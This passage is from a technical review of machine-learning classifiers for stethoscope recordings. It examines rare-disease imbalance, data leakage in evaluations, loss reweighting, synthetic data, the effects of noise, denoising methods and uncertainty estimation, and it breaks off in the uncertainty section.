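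Recordings of one patient capture the same chest and the same illness, often with the same stethoscope in the same room. The 13 bronchiolitis recordings come from six patients, so they vary much less than recordings of 13 different people would. If developers divide the patients into five groups and test on each in turn, the network learns what bronchiolitis sounds like from only four or five patients each time.

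A network can be trained on one of the two patients with lower respiratory infection and tested on the other. No fair test is possible for asthma, because only one patient has it. If that patient is in the training set, there is no asthma patient left to test on, and if the patient is in the test set, the network has no asthma recordings to learn from. Splitting the patient's recording between the sets would put asthma in both, but the test would measure whether the network recognises that patient.

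Combining collections adds patients with some rare diseases but not others. *RespCCT and FreqCCT* describes two small networks trained on ICBHI and two other public collections, with a total of 247 patients. COPD still made up 83 percent of the five-second clips. The extra collections raised the number of asthma patients from one to 33, but added nobody with an upper respiratory infection, bronchiectasis or bronchiolitis. Almost all the asthma clips (513 of 520) came from one collection, KAUH, so a network could learn to recognise KAUH recordings instead of asthma.

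### Perfect scores on small samples

A disease with few patients is also hard to test. Suppose a system correctly identifies all five test patients with a rare disease. Its measured sensitivity is 100 percent, but a system with a true sensitivity of 48 percent would get five out of five 2.5 percent of the time. By the usual convention, 48 percent is therefore the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. When all $n$ cases are correct, the lower end is

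$$0.025^{1/n}$$

To show a sensitivity of at least 95 percent in this way, a system would have to correctly identify 72 out of 72 patients with the disease. The ICBHI dataset has fewer than 72 patients with each disease, including COPD.

One of the *RespCCT* networks identified all 18 bronchiolitis clips in its test set. If the clips were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would have a lower bound of 81 percent. But they come from at most six patients, and six out of six gives a lower bound of only 54 percent. *RespCCT* describes its perfect scores on bronchiolitis and bronchiectasis as very uncertain.

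Even the 54 percent figure does not measure performance on new patients, because the network had already trained on clips from the patients in the test. The researchers divided the data by clip, and neighbouring clips overlapped by half. Before dividing the data, they also balanced the classes by adding copies with altered speed, pitch or noise until every disease had as many clips as COPD. This turned 91 bronchiolitis clips into 9,837, or about 108 versions of each. They then split these versions at random between training and testing, so the network probably trained on dozens of altered copies of every bronchiolitis clip in its test.

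### A test on six diagnoses

Nithinkumar and Anand (2026) report detailed results for each disease in *Investigation into respiratory sound classification for an imbalanced data set*. They left out asthma and lower respiratory infection, which had fewer than ten recordings each, and used the other 917 recordings. Their system reduces each recording to a long list of statistics, such as the average energy in each frequency band. It then passes the list through an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a flexible curve for each of its connections. The LSTM receives all the statistics for a recording in a single step, so it cannot use the order of the sounds.

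The system classified 94.5 percent of recordings correctly, while always answering "COPD" would have been correct for 86.5 percent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Diagnosis | Recordings | Recognised | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD | 793 | 782 (99%) | 98% |
| Pneumonia | 37 | 29 (78%) | 76% |
| Healthy | 35 | 29 (83%) | 71% |
| Upper respiratory infection | 23 | 9 (39%) | 50% |
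| Bronchiectasis | 16 | 13 (81%) | 87% |
| Bronchiolitis | 13 | 5 (38%) | 56% |

Excluding COPD, the model classified 85 of 124 recordings correctly (69 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the bronchiolitis result is about 14 to 68 percent, even if every recording is treated as independent.

The number of recordings does not fully explain these results, because the system did much better on bronchiectasis than on upper respiratory infections, which had more recordings. It labelled all three missed cases of bronchiectasis "COPD", which is consistent with a bias towards COPD. But it labelled nine upper respiratory infections "healthy" and only one "COPD", and it labelled five of the 13 bronchiolitis recordings "upper respiratory infection". An upper respiratory infection affects mainly the nose and throat, so the lungs may sound normal. For upper respiratory infections and bronchiolitis,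 similar sounds seem to contribute to the errors at least as much as the shortage of examples.

The test was also easier than a test on new patients. Nithinkumar and Anand divided the recordings into five groups with similar proportions of each disease, but they don't mention keeping each patient's recordings in the same group. COPD patients have 12 recordings each on average, so most COPD patients in a test group probably also had recordings in the training data. The researchers also used the test group to choose when to stop training, then reported their result on that same group.

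The study's main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives a rare disease as much weight as COPD. It averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across the five groups, while accuracy stayed between 92 and 96 percent. Each group contained only two or three bronchiolitis recordings, so one more correct answer could raise the sensitivity for that disease by 33 or 50 percentage points.

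### Changing the loss or the scores

Developers can give mistakes on rare diseases more weight in the loss. The weight is usually inversely proportional to the number of recordings, so in ICBHI the single asthma recording would count as much as all 793 COPD recordings together. This removes the advantage common diseases get from having more recordings, but makes the network depend heavily on a few examples. If the asthma recording contains a squeaking chair, the network can greatly reduce its loss by treating the squeak as a sign of asthma.

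Focal loss instead gives less weight to recordings that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. Under the ordinary loss, a recording with $p = 0.1$ counts about 45 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. With $\gamma = 2$, it counts about 14,500 times as much. This helps the network learn rare diseases, which it often gets wrong. But it also gives more weight to recordings with wrong labels or heavy noise, which are hard for other reasons.

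A simpler method changes the scores after training:

$$z'_k = z_k - \log \frac{n_k}{N} + \log q_k$$

The second term removes the frequency of the disease in the training data, and the third adds its frequency $q_k$ in the clinic where doctors will use the software. Developers can make a different correction for each clinic without retraining the network. But the correction relies on knowing how common each disease is at the clinic, and on accurate scores, which are hard to learn from a handful of patients.

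All three methods can increase false alarms. In the bell-curve example, suppose a clinic sees 5,000 patients with the common disease and 100 with the rare one. The original threshold detects 17 of the rare cases, with about 8 false alarms. Moving it back to the halfway point raises detections to 84 but false alarms to about 793, so fewer than one in ten "rare disease" answers are correct. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed case and the cost of a follow-up test.

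In *Resp-Agent*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on the same network. They combined five public collections into about 229,000 recordings in 16 classes. Before quality checks, 98.5 percent of the recordings came from healthy people or patients with COVID-19. Only 13 came from patients with pulmonary hemosiderosis (repeated bleeding into the lungs), six from patients with an object stuck in the airway, and three from patients with Kawasaki disease (a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels). The network received each recording with a short text about the patient or the recording. The researchers trained it on three of the collections and tested it on the other two, KAUH and a collection of coughs.

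| Training method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Macro F1, eight rarest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.9% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Class weights | 84.2% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Focal loss | 83.9% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Copies and altered copies | 75.2% | 0.17 | – |
| Synthetic recordings, chosen by class frequency | 87.6% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic recordings, chosen by a planning program | 88.7% | 0.60 | 0.42 |

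Class weights and focal loss improved the results on rare diseases and slightly lowered accuracy, as expected. But neither method gives the network new examples, and even with focal loss, the score for the rarest classes was very low.

### Copies and synthetic recordings

Oversampling repeats the rare recordings, often with small changes in pitch, speed or noise. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it gave worse results than no oversampling. They suggest that the changes damaged brief sounds such as crackles, and that the network learned superficial features of the few original recordings that did not carry over to other patients and devices.

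Nithinkumar and Anand used a related method called SMOTE, which creates new examples between existing ones. It takes the list of statistics for one recording, $x_i$, picks a similar recording of the same disease, $x_j$, and calculates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If both recordings come from the same patient, the new example lies between two versions of that patient. Even with different patients, it cannot represent a form of the disease that lies outside the range of the originals.

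SMOTE alone raised the system's macro F1 from 0.58 to 0.62, and focal loss alone raised it to 0.63. Using both, along with altered copies of the recordings, raised macro F1 to 0.70 and the F1 for bronchiolitis from 0.20 to 0.45. These gains may not carry over to other hospitals, because the training and test recordings came from the same collection and probably from many of the same patients.

Synthetic recordings offer more variety. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator to produce a new recording of a named disease in the acoustic style of a sample recording. It could therefore generate recordings of a rare disease with the stethoscope characteristics and background sounds found in recordings of common ones. They used a language model to identify the diagnostic network's weaknesses and choose which recordings to generate to address them. With 50,000 synthetic recordings, the network's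 macro F1 nearly tripled.

This is the largest improvement from any of these remedies, but it is weak evidence that the remedy helps with the very rarest diseases. Lower respiratory infection, one of the eight rarest classes, has only two recordings in the combined data. Both come from ICBHI, which the researchers used for training, so the test set contained none. The published class counts combine all five collections, so they don't show how many of the other seven classes were in the test set.

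The researchers also used their own diagnostic network to check whether the synthetic sounds matched the requested disease. It classified about 98 percent of the synthetic bronchiolitis recordings as bronchiolitis. But the real data contained only 18 bronchiolitis recordings, so the generator and the network may just have learned the same features from the same few patients. It would be better to have lung specialists listen without knowing which recordings were synthetic, and then test the network on new patients with bronchiolitis.

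*C2GA* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains with another generator. The system translates each spectrogram into a sequence of codes from a dictionary of 1,024. A second network learns which codes follow one another in each class and generates new sequences, which a decoder turns back into spectrograms. On 1,968 ICBHI clips in three classes, the synthetic examples raised accuracy from 45.2 to 49.9 percent, while focal loss raised it to 46.5 percent.

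On a larger set of 6,471 clips, labelled either normal or "wet rales" (a type of crackle), accuracy rose from 76.0 to 78.2 percent. That was the best result from 16 combinations of the number and weight of synthetic clips, and half of the combinations gained less than 0.8 points. Ma and colleagues tested the system only on types of sound, so their results do not show whether it could produce a convincing example of a disease with six known patients.

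### Pretrained models and few-shot learning

A network pretrained on a large library of audio doesn't have to learn from scratch how to recognise pitch, rhythm or a sudden click, so it can learn a new task from fewer examples. But it still needs recordings from patients to learn which sounds go with which disease. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their sound-only network with one pretrained on speech, macro F1 rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. PulmoVec also used a large pretrained network and still could not reliably sort children into disease groups.

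Few-shot learning is a way of training a network to tell classes apart from a few examples of each. In a common version, the prototypical network, the software turns each recording into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and averages the $S$ examples of each class into a prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} f(x_i)$$

A new recording gets the label of the nearest prototype. Each class has one prototype, however common it is, so a recording would not be more likely to be labeled COPD just because COPD is common.

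*Cough Classification using Few-Shot Learning* (Sendhil Kumar, Shetty and Vhaduri, 2025) used this method to sort coughs into COVID-19, flu and healthy. With 15 examples per class, it was right 74.9 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 33 percent of the time if the classes are equally common. The result is promising, but none of the three classes is rare, and the study used coughs rather than stethoscope recordings. ICBHI also has fewer than 15 patients for every disease except COPD, so it could not supply 15 examples from different people for the other diseases.

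The method is also sensitive to unusual patients. If patients vary around the true average with standard deviation $\sigma$, a prototype built from $S$ patients has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{S}$. This error is $0.26\sigma$ for 15 patients, $0.41\sigma$ for the six with bronchiolitis, and $\sigma$ for the one with asthma. Extra recordings of the same patients barely reduce it.

### Diseases that are not on the list

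None of these remedies helps with a disease that the software has no class for. The software has to give the patient some other diagnosis, often a common one, unless it can detect an unfamiliar recording and return no diagnosis.

Missing disease classes could affect many hospital patients. Among the 871 people in the 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, 13.1 percent had lung cancer or a lung mass, 5.4 percent had tuberculosis, and 12.9 percent had pulmonary fibrosis or a related disease. ICBHI has no class for any of these. Nithinkumar and Anand also left out asthma, so their system could not have correctly diagnosed the roughly 44 percent of patients in Kim's study who had asthma or one of these other diseases.

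Researchers often shorten the list further because they have too few recordings. *A New Shapley-Based Feature Selection Method in a Clinical Decision Support System* left out asthma and lower respiratory infection. *A temporal dependency feature in lower dimension for lung sound signal classification* also left out bronchiectasis. Leaving out a class is reasonable when it is too small to test, but the accuracy figure then excludes those patients. The KAUH collection includes patients with heart failure and lung fibrosis, according to *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope*, but the *RespCCT* networks have no class for either.

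An "other" class can help only if it contains enough variety. *Early Diagnosis of Pneumonia and Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* describes a system with four classes: healthy, pneumonia, COPD and other respiratory diseases. By its counts, "other" combines 1,397 coronavirus cases with 30 cases of five other diseases. A network could classify 98 percent of this class correctly by recognising only coronavirus.

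Wu and colleagues went further and merged all lung diseases into one "abnormal" class. They also balanced the data by using only 30 normal recordings and six from each of five diseases, discarding 787 of the 793 COPD recordings. The system was right 73.3 percent of the time. A doctor can act on an "abnormal" result by ordering more tests, but six recordings per disease were too few to show which diseases the system tends to miss.

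Heart software has the same gaps. The Cambridge system cannot report the rare murmurs in diastole. The model adapted for Bangladesh has high sensitivity, but only as measured across all congenital heart defects combined. If nine in ten patients had the same common defect, the model could miss most of the rarer ones and still reach that sensitivity.

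## How noise hides and imitates signs of disease

Noise can cause software to misjudge a recording even when the disease is common and its sound is distinctive. The software misses cases when noise covers a crackle or a murmur, and it raises false alarms when noise resembles one.

### Noise by source

Most kinds of noise can do both:

| Noise | How it hides a sign | How it imitates one |
|---|---|---|
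| Speech, televisions, ward equipment | Covers faint murmurs and crackles at the same frequencies | Vowels, alarms and ringing phones are steady tones, like wheezes |
| Stethoscope rubbing on skin or cloth | Covers whole breaths or heartbeats | Short scrapes resemble crackles, and knocks resemble heart sounds |
| Crying and movement | Drown out the chest | A cry has a musical pitch, like a wheeze |
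| Heart sounds in a lung recording | Cover low-pitched sounds such as rhonchi | A brief thud can resemble a coarse crackle |
| Breath in a heart recording | Covers soft murmurs | Resembles a murmur |
| Clipping | Cuts off the peaks of loud sounds | Adds frequencies that were not in the chest |
| Compression | Discards faint sounds | Adds faint sounds before a sudden one |

*A Low-Noise-Level Heart Sound System Based on Novel Thorax-Integration Head Design* reports that noise from handling a commercial stethoscope looked so much like the first and second heart sounds that it was hard to filter out. A program could mistake this noise for a heartbeat and misplace systole.

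In heart recordings, crying mainly hides signs of disease. *Classification of Children's Heart Sounds With Noise Reduction* shows a recording of a child with a systolic murmur in which a loud cry almost completely hides one heartbeat. The cry overlapped with heart sounds above 155 Hz, so a simple filter could not separate the two. In lung recordings, a cry could also be mistaken for a wheeze, but this error is avoidable. The program in *A wheeze recognition algorithm for practical implementation in children* correctly rejected examples of crying, voices and heartbeats, and it detected mild wheezes in crying infants.

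*An automated tool for localization of heart sound components* notes that electronic stethoscopes can reduce room noise in lung recordings but not noise from the heart. The heartbeat reaches the sensor through the chest, just as breath sounds do.

Clipping happens when a sound exceeds the largest value the converter can store. This flattens the top of the wave, destroying any detail there and adding new frequencies. A clipped 200 Hz tone, for example, gains weaker tones at 600 and 1,000 Hz, so a low rhonchus could resemble a wheeze. Compression formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that a louder sound would hide from a human listener, and these could include a faint murmur. Compression can also spread a sudden sound into the few milliseconds before it begins. None of the experiments below measures the effect of clipping or compression, so it is unclear how many errors they cause.

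### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of everything else, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise are equally powerful. At 10 dB the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at −10 dB it is one tenth as powerful.

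Noise can hide one sign of disease while leaving another detectable, even at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a wheeze and a steady hiss are equally powerful. The hiss is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 Hz, and the wheeze is confined to a band 40 Hz wide. Only a fiftieth of the hiss's power falls in that band, so the wheeze is 50 times as powerful as the hiss there (17 dB). A crackle spreads its energy over about 1,000 Hz, so it stands out much less from the hiss at any one frequency.

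Timing matters too. A click lasting 15 ms barely changes the average ratio of an 8-second recording, but it can completely cover a crackle.

### How noise lowers certainty

The bell-curve example from the section on rare diseases can also show the effect of noise. Suppose normal and abnormal patients are equally common, and a model's average scores for the two groups are two standard deviations apart. If $d$ is the distance between the averages and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within each group, then

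$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{odds for a typical abnormal patient} = e^{d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A typical abnormal patient here is one with the average score for that group. Noise scatters the scores and so increases the variance:

| Variance | AUC | Probability that a typical abnormal patient is abnormal | Sensitivity and specificity, threshold halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
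| Original | 0.92 | 88% | 84% |
| Doubled | 0.84 | 73% | 76% |
| Quadrupled | 0.76 | 62% | 69% |

These probabilities are correct only if the model accounts for how noisy the recordings are. If noise quadruples the variance of the scores, a model fitted to clean recordings still gives the typical abnormal score an 88 percent probability of being abnormal, when the correct figure is 62 percent. For more extreme scores, the model can understate the chance that the patient is normal by a larger factor. For a score one (noisy) standard deviation above the abnormal average, it puts that chance at 0.2 percent, when the correct figure is 18 percent. The share of normal patients whom the model calls abnormal with at least 88 percent confidence rises from 2 to 16 percent.

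Noise can also push all the scores in one direction. If it lowers every score in the original example by one standard deviation, sensitivity falls from 84 to 50 percent and specificity rises to 98 percent. If it raises every score by the same amount, sensitivity rises to 98 percent and specificity falls to 50 percent. The AUC stays at 0.92 in both cases. Researchers therefore have to report sensitivity and specificity separately to show whether noise mainly hid signs of disease or mainly imitated them.

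### Noise added to lung recordings

Tzeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Robustness and Clinical Applicability of Automatic Respiratory Sound Classification*, did report them separately. They used an electronic stethoscope to record 38 noises in a Taiwanese hospital: the stethoscope moving on fabric, sounds from around the building, and patients talking, coughing or snoring. They mixed these into breaths from the ICBHI dataset and into recordings from 1,985 people at the hospital's emergency department. The test used signal-to-noise ratios from 2.5 to 17.5 dB, so the chest sounds were always louder than the noise.

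The table gives averages over ten training runs, as sensitivity / specificity in percent. The last two rows show remedies discussed below.

| Recordings | ICBHI | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71 / 87 | 62 / 90 |
| Noise added to the test only | 41 / 50 | 36 / 91 |
| Noise added to training and test | 55 / 75 | 34 / 95 |
| Noise added, then reduced by a denoising network | 61 / 73 | 43 / 93 |

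In the emergency department recordings, the noise hid signs of disease but rarely imitated them. Sensitivity fell by 26 points, while specificity hardly changed. In the ICBHI recordings, the noise both hid and imitated signs, and the model labelled half of the normal breaths as abnormal.

The type of error also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the ICBHI test with an Audio Spectrogram Transformer, specificity fell from 76 to 19 percent, so the network flagged about four in five normal breaths as abnormal. Sensitivity fell from 65 to 30 percent.

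The clean ICBHI result averages 79 percent, about 12 points above the best Score on the official test. This suggests that the researchers' own data split made the task easier, perhaps because breaths from some patients were in both the training and test sets. Noise could therefore affect results for new patients differently.

Seven senior physicians also labelled a quarter of the ICBHI test breaths, without knowing which ones were noisy:

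| Recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23% | 72% | 2.9 |
| Noisy | 17% | 75% | 2.3 |
| Denoised | 28% | 72% | 2.7 |

Noise mainly hid signs from the physicians too, but unlike the model in the worked example, they became less confident. Even on clean recordings, their sensitivity was so low that they evidently disagreed with many of the ICBHI labels, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

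Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in recordings that were already noisy. Without their synthetic examples, some versions of their model had trouble distinguishing normal breathing from wet rales.

### Noise added to heart recordings

Shariat Panah, Hines and McKeever compared 21 kinds of noise in *Exploring the impact of noise and degradations on heart sound classification models* (2022). They mixed each of 16 clean heart recordings, half of them normal, with every kind of noise at ten levels from −10 to 40 dB. They trained four models on noisy versions of eight recordings and tested them on noisy versions of the other eight.

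Across all the noises and noise levels, the best model recognised an average of 82 percent of normal recordings and 83 percent of abnormal ones. Another model recognised 89 percent of the normal recordings but only 63 percent of the abnormal ones. The best model's accuracy ranged from 73 to 93 percent depending on the noise. The study doesn't divide these accuracy figures into missed cases and false alarms.

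Long noises did more harm than short ones. A cough may cover only a heartbeat or two, while a dishwasher covers all of them. Artificial hiss and household sounds also harmed every model more than movement or body sounds did. In the group's earlier survey, 13 clinicians likewise found surrounding sounds more disruptive than movement or body sounds.

The two neural networks were right more than 80 percent of the time on long recordings and less than half the time on those lasting about three seconds. A short recording has fewer clean heartbeats to compare. But all the short test recordings came from two originals, so the networks may have done worse only because those two hearts were hard to classify.

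Ladislaus and colleagues tested two murmur detectors on CirCor patients. With hiss at 0 dB and a majority vote over each patient's results, one detector was right for 81 percent of patients and the other for 21 percent. Labelling every patient "absent" would have been right for 74 percent, and labelling every patient "present" for 19 percent. The weaker detector may therefore have labelled nearly everyone "present", but the study does not give the breakdown.

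The stronger program's preprocessing improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 to 12 dB, while the weaker one's worsened it by 4 to 9 dB, so the two networks received recordings with different levels of noise. The comparison is useful for choosing between the complete programs, but it does not show which network is more robust to noise.

Ladislaus and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a program's confidence and how often it was right. Across the noisy tests, the error was 0.21 to 0.22 for the stronger program and 0.31 to 0.33 for the weaker one. Gaps this large make the stated probabilities unreliable. They report no figures for clean recordings, so the noise may not have caused all of the error.

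### Noise in a children's ward

Artificial mixtures may differ from real hospital noise. *Performance of an artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting lung sounds from children* (Hoekstra, Chagomerana and colleagues, 2025) reports on recordings of 100 young children with severe pneumonia in a Malawian ward. Software used the stethoscope's microphones to reduce background noise, but the listening panel still could not interpret 69 of the 566 recordings (12 percent).

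On the other 497, the program flagged 80 percent of the recordings the panel called abnormal and cleared 87 percent of those the panel called normal. These figures leave out the noisiest recordings, so they probably overstate how well the program would do on everything a nurse records.

The odds that the program agreed with the panel were 49 percent lower for uncooperative children. If it agreed on 85 percent of recordings from cooperative children, it would agree on about 74 percent from uncooperative ones. The study does not report whether the extra disagreements were missed signs or false alarms. Both are plausible, because noise from movement can mask breath sounds, and the program cannot distinguish throat or voice sounds from lung sounds. It also must label each recording "normal" or "abnormal", even when no breath is audible.

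### Filters and extra microphones

A band-pass filter keeps only a chosen range of frequencies. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Differential Denoising for Respiratory Sounds Classification*, warn that filtering to the usual range of 100 to 2,000 Hz removes the parts of crackles above 2,000 Hz. Most of a crackle's energy is lower, so the crackle doesn't disappear, but losing the high frequencies makes its start less sharp, and it looks more like ordinary breathing.

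According to *A kind of integrated serial algorithms for noise reduction*, engineers traditionally reduce noise in lung recordings by removing everything below a limit of 50 to 150 Hz, although lung sounds begin at 20 Hz. Common filters let through only half the power at the limit itself, so a filter set to 150 Hz weakens a typical rhonchus, which is at about that frequency. It also leaves some of the heartbeat in the recording, because heart sounds extend well above 150 Hz.

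Wu and colleagues used principal component analysis to remove the heartbeat from each recording. The analysis split the recording into patterns, from strongest to weakest, and they discarded the strongest ones, which together made up 95 percent of the variation. They reasoned that the heartbeat accounts for more than 80 percent of the signal and that abnormal sounds are among the weaker patterns. That is reasonable for a soft murmur, but the method could discard a loud one along with the heartbeat. It also keeps faint noise.

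They also tried a second microphone on the back of the stethoscope, which picks up the room so that a circuit can subtract its signal from the main one. This works only if the two signals line up in time. If one arrives late by a time $\tau$, the noise that remains at frequency $f$, as a fraction of its original amplitude, is

$$2\,|\sin(\pi f \tau)|$$

With a delay of half a millisecond, subtraction removes about 69 percent of the noise amplitude at 100 Hz but doubles it at 1,000 Hz. So it could reduce a low rumble while making speech louder.

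Another approach is to use only the cleaner parts of a recording. In *An LSTM-based Listener for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, Gemke, Spicher and Kacprowski discarded heartbeats with unusually large swings in loudness, which often contained crying or talking, and kept the ten most regular of the rest. When a murmur varies from beat to beat, this method may keep the beats where it is faintest, because turbulent blood flow makes an irregular sound.

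Marocchi, Fynn and Rong (2026), in *Noise-Robust Contrastive Learning with an MFCC-Conformer For Coronary Artery Disease Detection*, used extra microphones to find noisy segments and excluded those segments from training. Accuracy in detecting narrowed heart arteries rose from 74.3 to 78.4 percent in 297 people. The gain shows that noisy training examples can reduce accuracy, at least for this task.

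### Training with added noise

Developers can also mix noise into the training recordings so that the network learns to recognise signs of disease despite it. In Tzeng and colleagues' results, this recovered about half of the lost sensitivity and two thirds of the lost specificity on ICBHI. In the emergency department recordings, it raised specificity from 91 to 95 percent but lowered sensitivity from 36 to 34 percent.

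The loss can be much larger. Training another version of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer with noise lowered its sensitivity on noisy ICBHI breaths from 35 to 24 percent and raised its specificity from 23 to 88 percent. The network had given far too many false alarms before this training, but afterwards it missed or mislabelled about three quarters of the abnormal breaths.

Even a perfectly trained model can become less sensitive in this way. In the worked example, suppose four in five patients are normal and the model picks the more likely answer for each patient. On clean recordings, it detects 62 percent of abnormal patients. When the variance quadruples, the scores carry less information, so the model relies more on how common normal patients are and detects only 19 percent. Its specificity rises from 95 to 97 percent. Tzeng and colleagues balanced the classes during training, so this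 effect cannot fully explain their results.

Training on noisy recordings can help a detector catch more murmurs but also cause more false alarms. When Ladislaus and colleagues trained a murmur detector further on such recordings, its specificity fell, but its sensitivity on recordings with a few artificial clicks rose from 74 to 83 percent.

### Learned denoising

A denoising network is meant to remove noise from a recording before it reaches the classifier. Developers train the network to reproduce clean recordings from copies with added noise. One advantage over training the classifier itself on noisy recordings is that doctors can also listen to the denoised version.

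Tzeng and colleagues tried four such networks. The one in the table, CMGAN, was originally trained to clean up speech. Compared with noise training, it raised sensitivity by 6 points on ICBHI and 8 on the emergency recordings, but lowered specificity by 2 to 3 points. On ICBHI, it was clearly better than noise training for friction and patient noises, but not always for noise from the surroundings.

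When one version of another network, Wave-U-Net, was used to denoise the emergency recordings, the classifier's sensitivity was 29 percent, lower than without denoising. Specificity was 98 percent, and because most of the recordings were normal, accuracy was 86 percent, slightly higher than on the clean recordings. Tzeng and colleagues found that the weaker networks either removed high frequencies or left too much noise, and that the classifier then tended to label recordings normal.

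Denoising networks also need clean recordings for training, but real chest recordings are rarely clean. Tzeng and colleagues used a general audio program to exclude recordings in which it detected speech, music, animals or fire. This removed about 3 percent of normal ICBHI breaths and 3 percent of those with crackles, but 7 percent of those with wheezes and 12 percent of those with both. Perhaps the program misclassified some wheezes as music or animal sounds. The remaining recordings could still contain heartbeats and friction, which the denoising network would learn to preserve as part of the clean sound.

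The physicians' sensitivity was higher on denoised recordings than on the original clean ones (28 versus 23 percent). The network may have removed some noise that was already in the originals. If it had instead added sounds that resemble crackles, specificity should have fallen, but it was almost the same.

Dong and colleagues avoid the need for clean recordings by training the denoising and the classification together, using only the labels. Their system first breaks the spectrogram down into patterns, according to how quickly the energy changes over time and across frequencies. A small network gives each pattern a weight $x$, which the system then shrinks:

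$$S(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - 0.02,\ 0)$$

A pattern with a weight of 0.50 keeps 0.48 of its strength, and one with a weight of 0.01 disappears.

The next step, differential attention, calculates two maps that weight each moment by how much it matters, then subtracts a share $\lambda$ of the second map from the first. For example, both maps might give a hum a weight of 0.3, while a crackle gets 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the subtraction reduces the hum's weight to 0.06 but the crackle's only to 0.32. The network learns both maps and $\lambda$ from the training data.

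On the official ICBHI test, the system had a specificity of 85.1 percent, a sensitivity of 45.9 percent and a Score of 65.5, compared with 77.1, 42.0 and 59.6 for a plain Audio Spectrogram Transformer. This is a substantial improvement, with no loss of sensitivity. But Dong and colleagues did not test the system at different noise levels, so the gain may come partly from better classification in general. The system also has no separate examples of noise, so it can learn to remove a faint crackle as readily as a hum if the crackle does not help it predict the training labels.

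### Giving poor recordings less influence

Instead of cleaning a noisy recording, developers can make the network learn less from it. Kim and colleagues' 2026 system, QLung, gives each recording a quality score between 0 and 1:

$$Q = 1 - 0.7H + 0.3R$$

$H$ measures how evenly the energy is spread across frequencies, and $R$ measures loudness, both on standardised scales. Hiss has a high $H$, and a weak recording has a low $R$.

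During training, QLung represents each recording and each class as a direction in space. The network has to place each recording closer to the right class than to any other by a certain angle, called the margin. The margin increases with the quality of the recording, up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The network therefore has to separate good recordings more clearly from the other classes, and is under less pressure to memorise the noise in poor ones. QLung averages this margin with another that favours rare classes.

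Adding the quality score raised specificity from 76 to 81 percent and lowered sensitivity from 44 to 40 percent. Both measures varied by about 4 to 6 points between training runs, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. The full system's sensitivity was 42 percent, about the same as with ordinary training, and its specificity was 82 percent, about 5 points higher.

The full system missed more crackles than a model with ordinary training. It recognised 51 percent of breaths with crackles, compared with 59 percent under ordinary training, and labelled 45 percent of them normal, compared with 38 percent. But it mistook fewer normal breaths for crackles (10 percent, compared with 16 percent). The quality score may have contributed to the missed crackles, because it partly measures the signs of disease themselves. A wheeze concentrates its energy at a few frequencies, which raises the score,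 while a crackle spreads its energy widely, as noise does.

The score can also rate a bad recording highly. A quiet breath with $H = 0.8$ and $R = 0.2$ scores 0.50. If a loud alarm changes these values to 0.4 and 0.6, the score rises to 0.90, and the network has to learn more from a recording in which the alarm may have covered the breath.

Still, QLung did better than earlier systems when Kim and colleagues trained it on ICBHI and tested it on children's recordings from another collection, SPRSound. With the best of the networks they tried, it raised sensitivity from 42 to 45 percent and specificity from 71 to 75 percent. The average of the two varied by 3.5 points between training runs, about as much as the gain.

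## When a system should say that it does not know

Some recordings are too noisy or ambiguous for a reliable answer, whatever filter or network the developers use. A program can then abstain by giving no result and prompting the user to record again or refer the patient. To do this well, it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong. The best response also depends on why the result is uncertain.

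### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the recording itself. If a cry covers the heartbeat, or if two diseases produce the same crackles, more training data will not help the program find the right answer, but a quieter recording or a different test might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data. If a program has learned bronchiolitis from only six patients, recordings of more patients would help.

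Noise and overlapping sounds mainly cause aleatoric uncertainty, and rare diseases mainly cause epistemic uncertainty, but noise can cause both. In *Beat-wise uncertainty learning for murmur detection in heart sounds*, Wang, Fan and colleagues treat an ambiguous heart sound as aleatoric, and a segment with no recognisable heartbeat as epistemic because it is unlike the heart sounds in the training data. Training on more noise would help a program recognise such a segment as noise but would not recover the heartbeat.

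One way to separate the two is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. Entropy measures how undecided a probability $p$ is, from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even chance:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If $M$ networks give a murmur the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar{p}$, then

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad \text{epistemic} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

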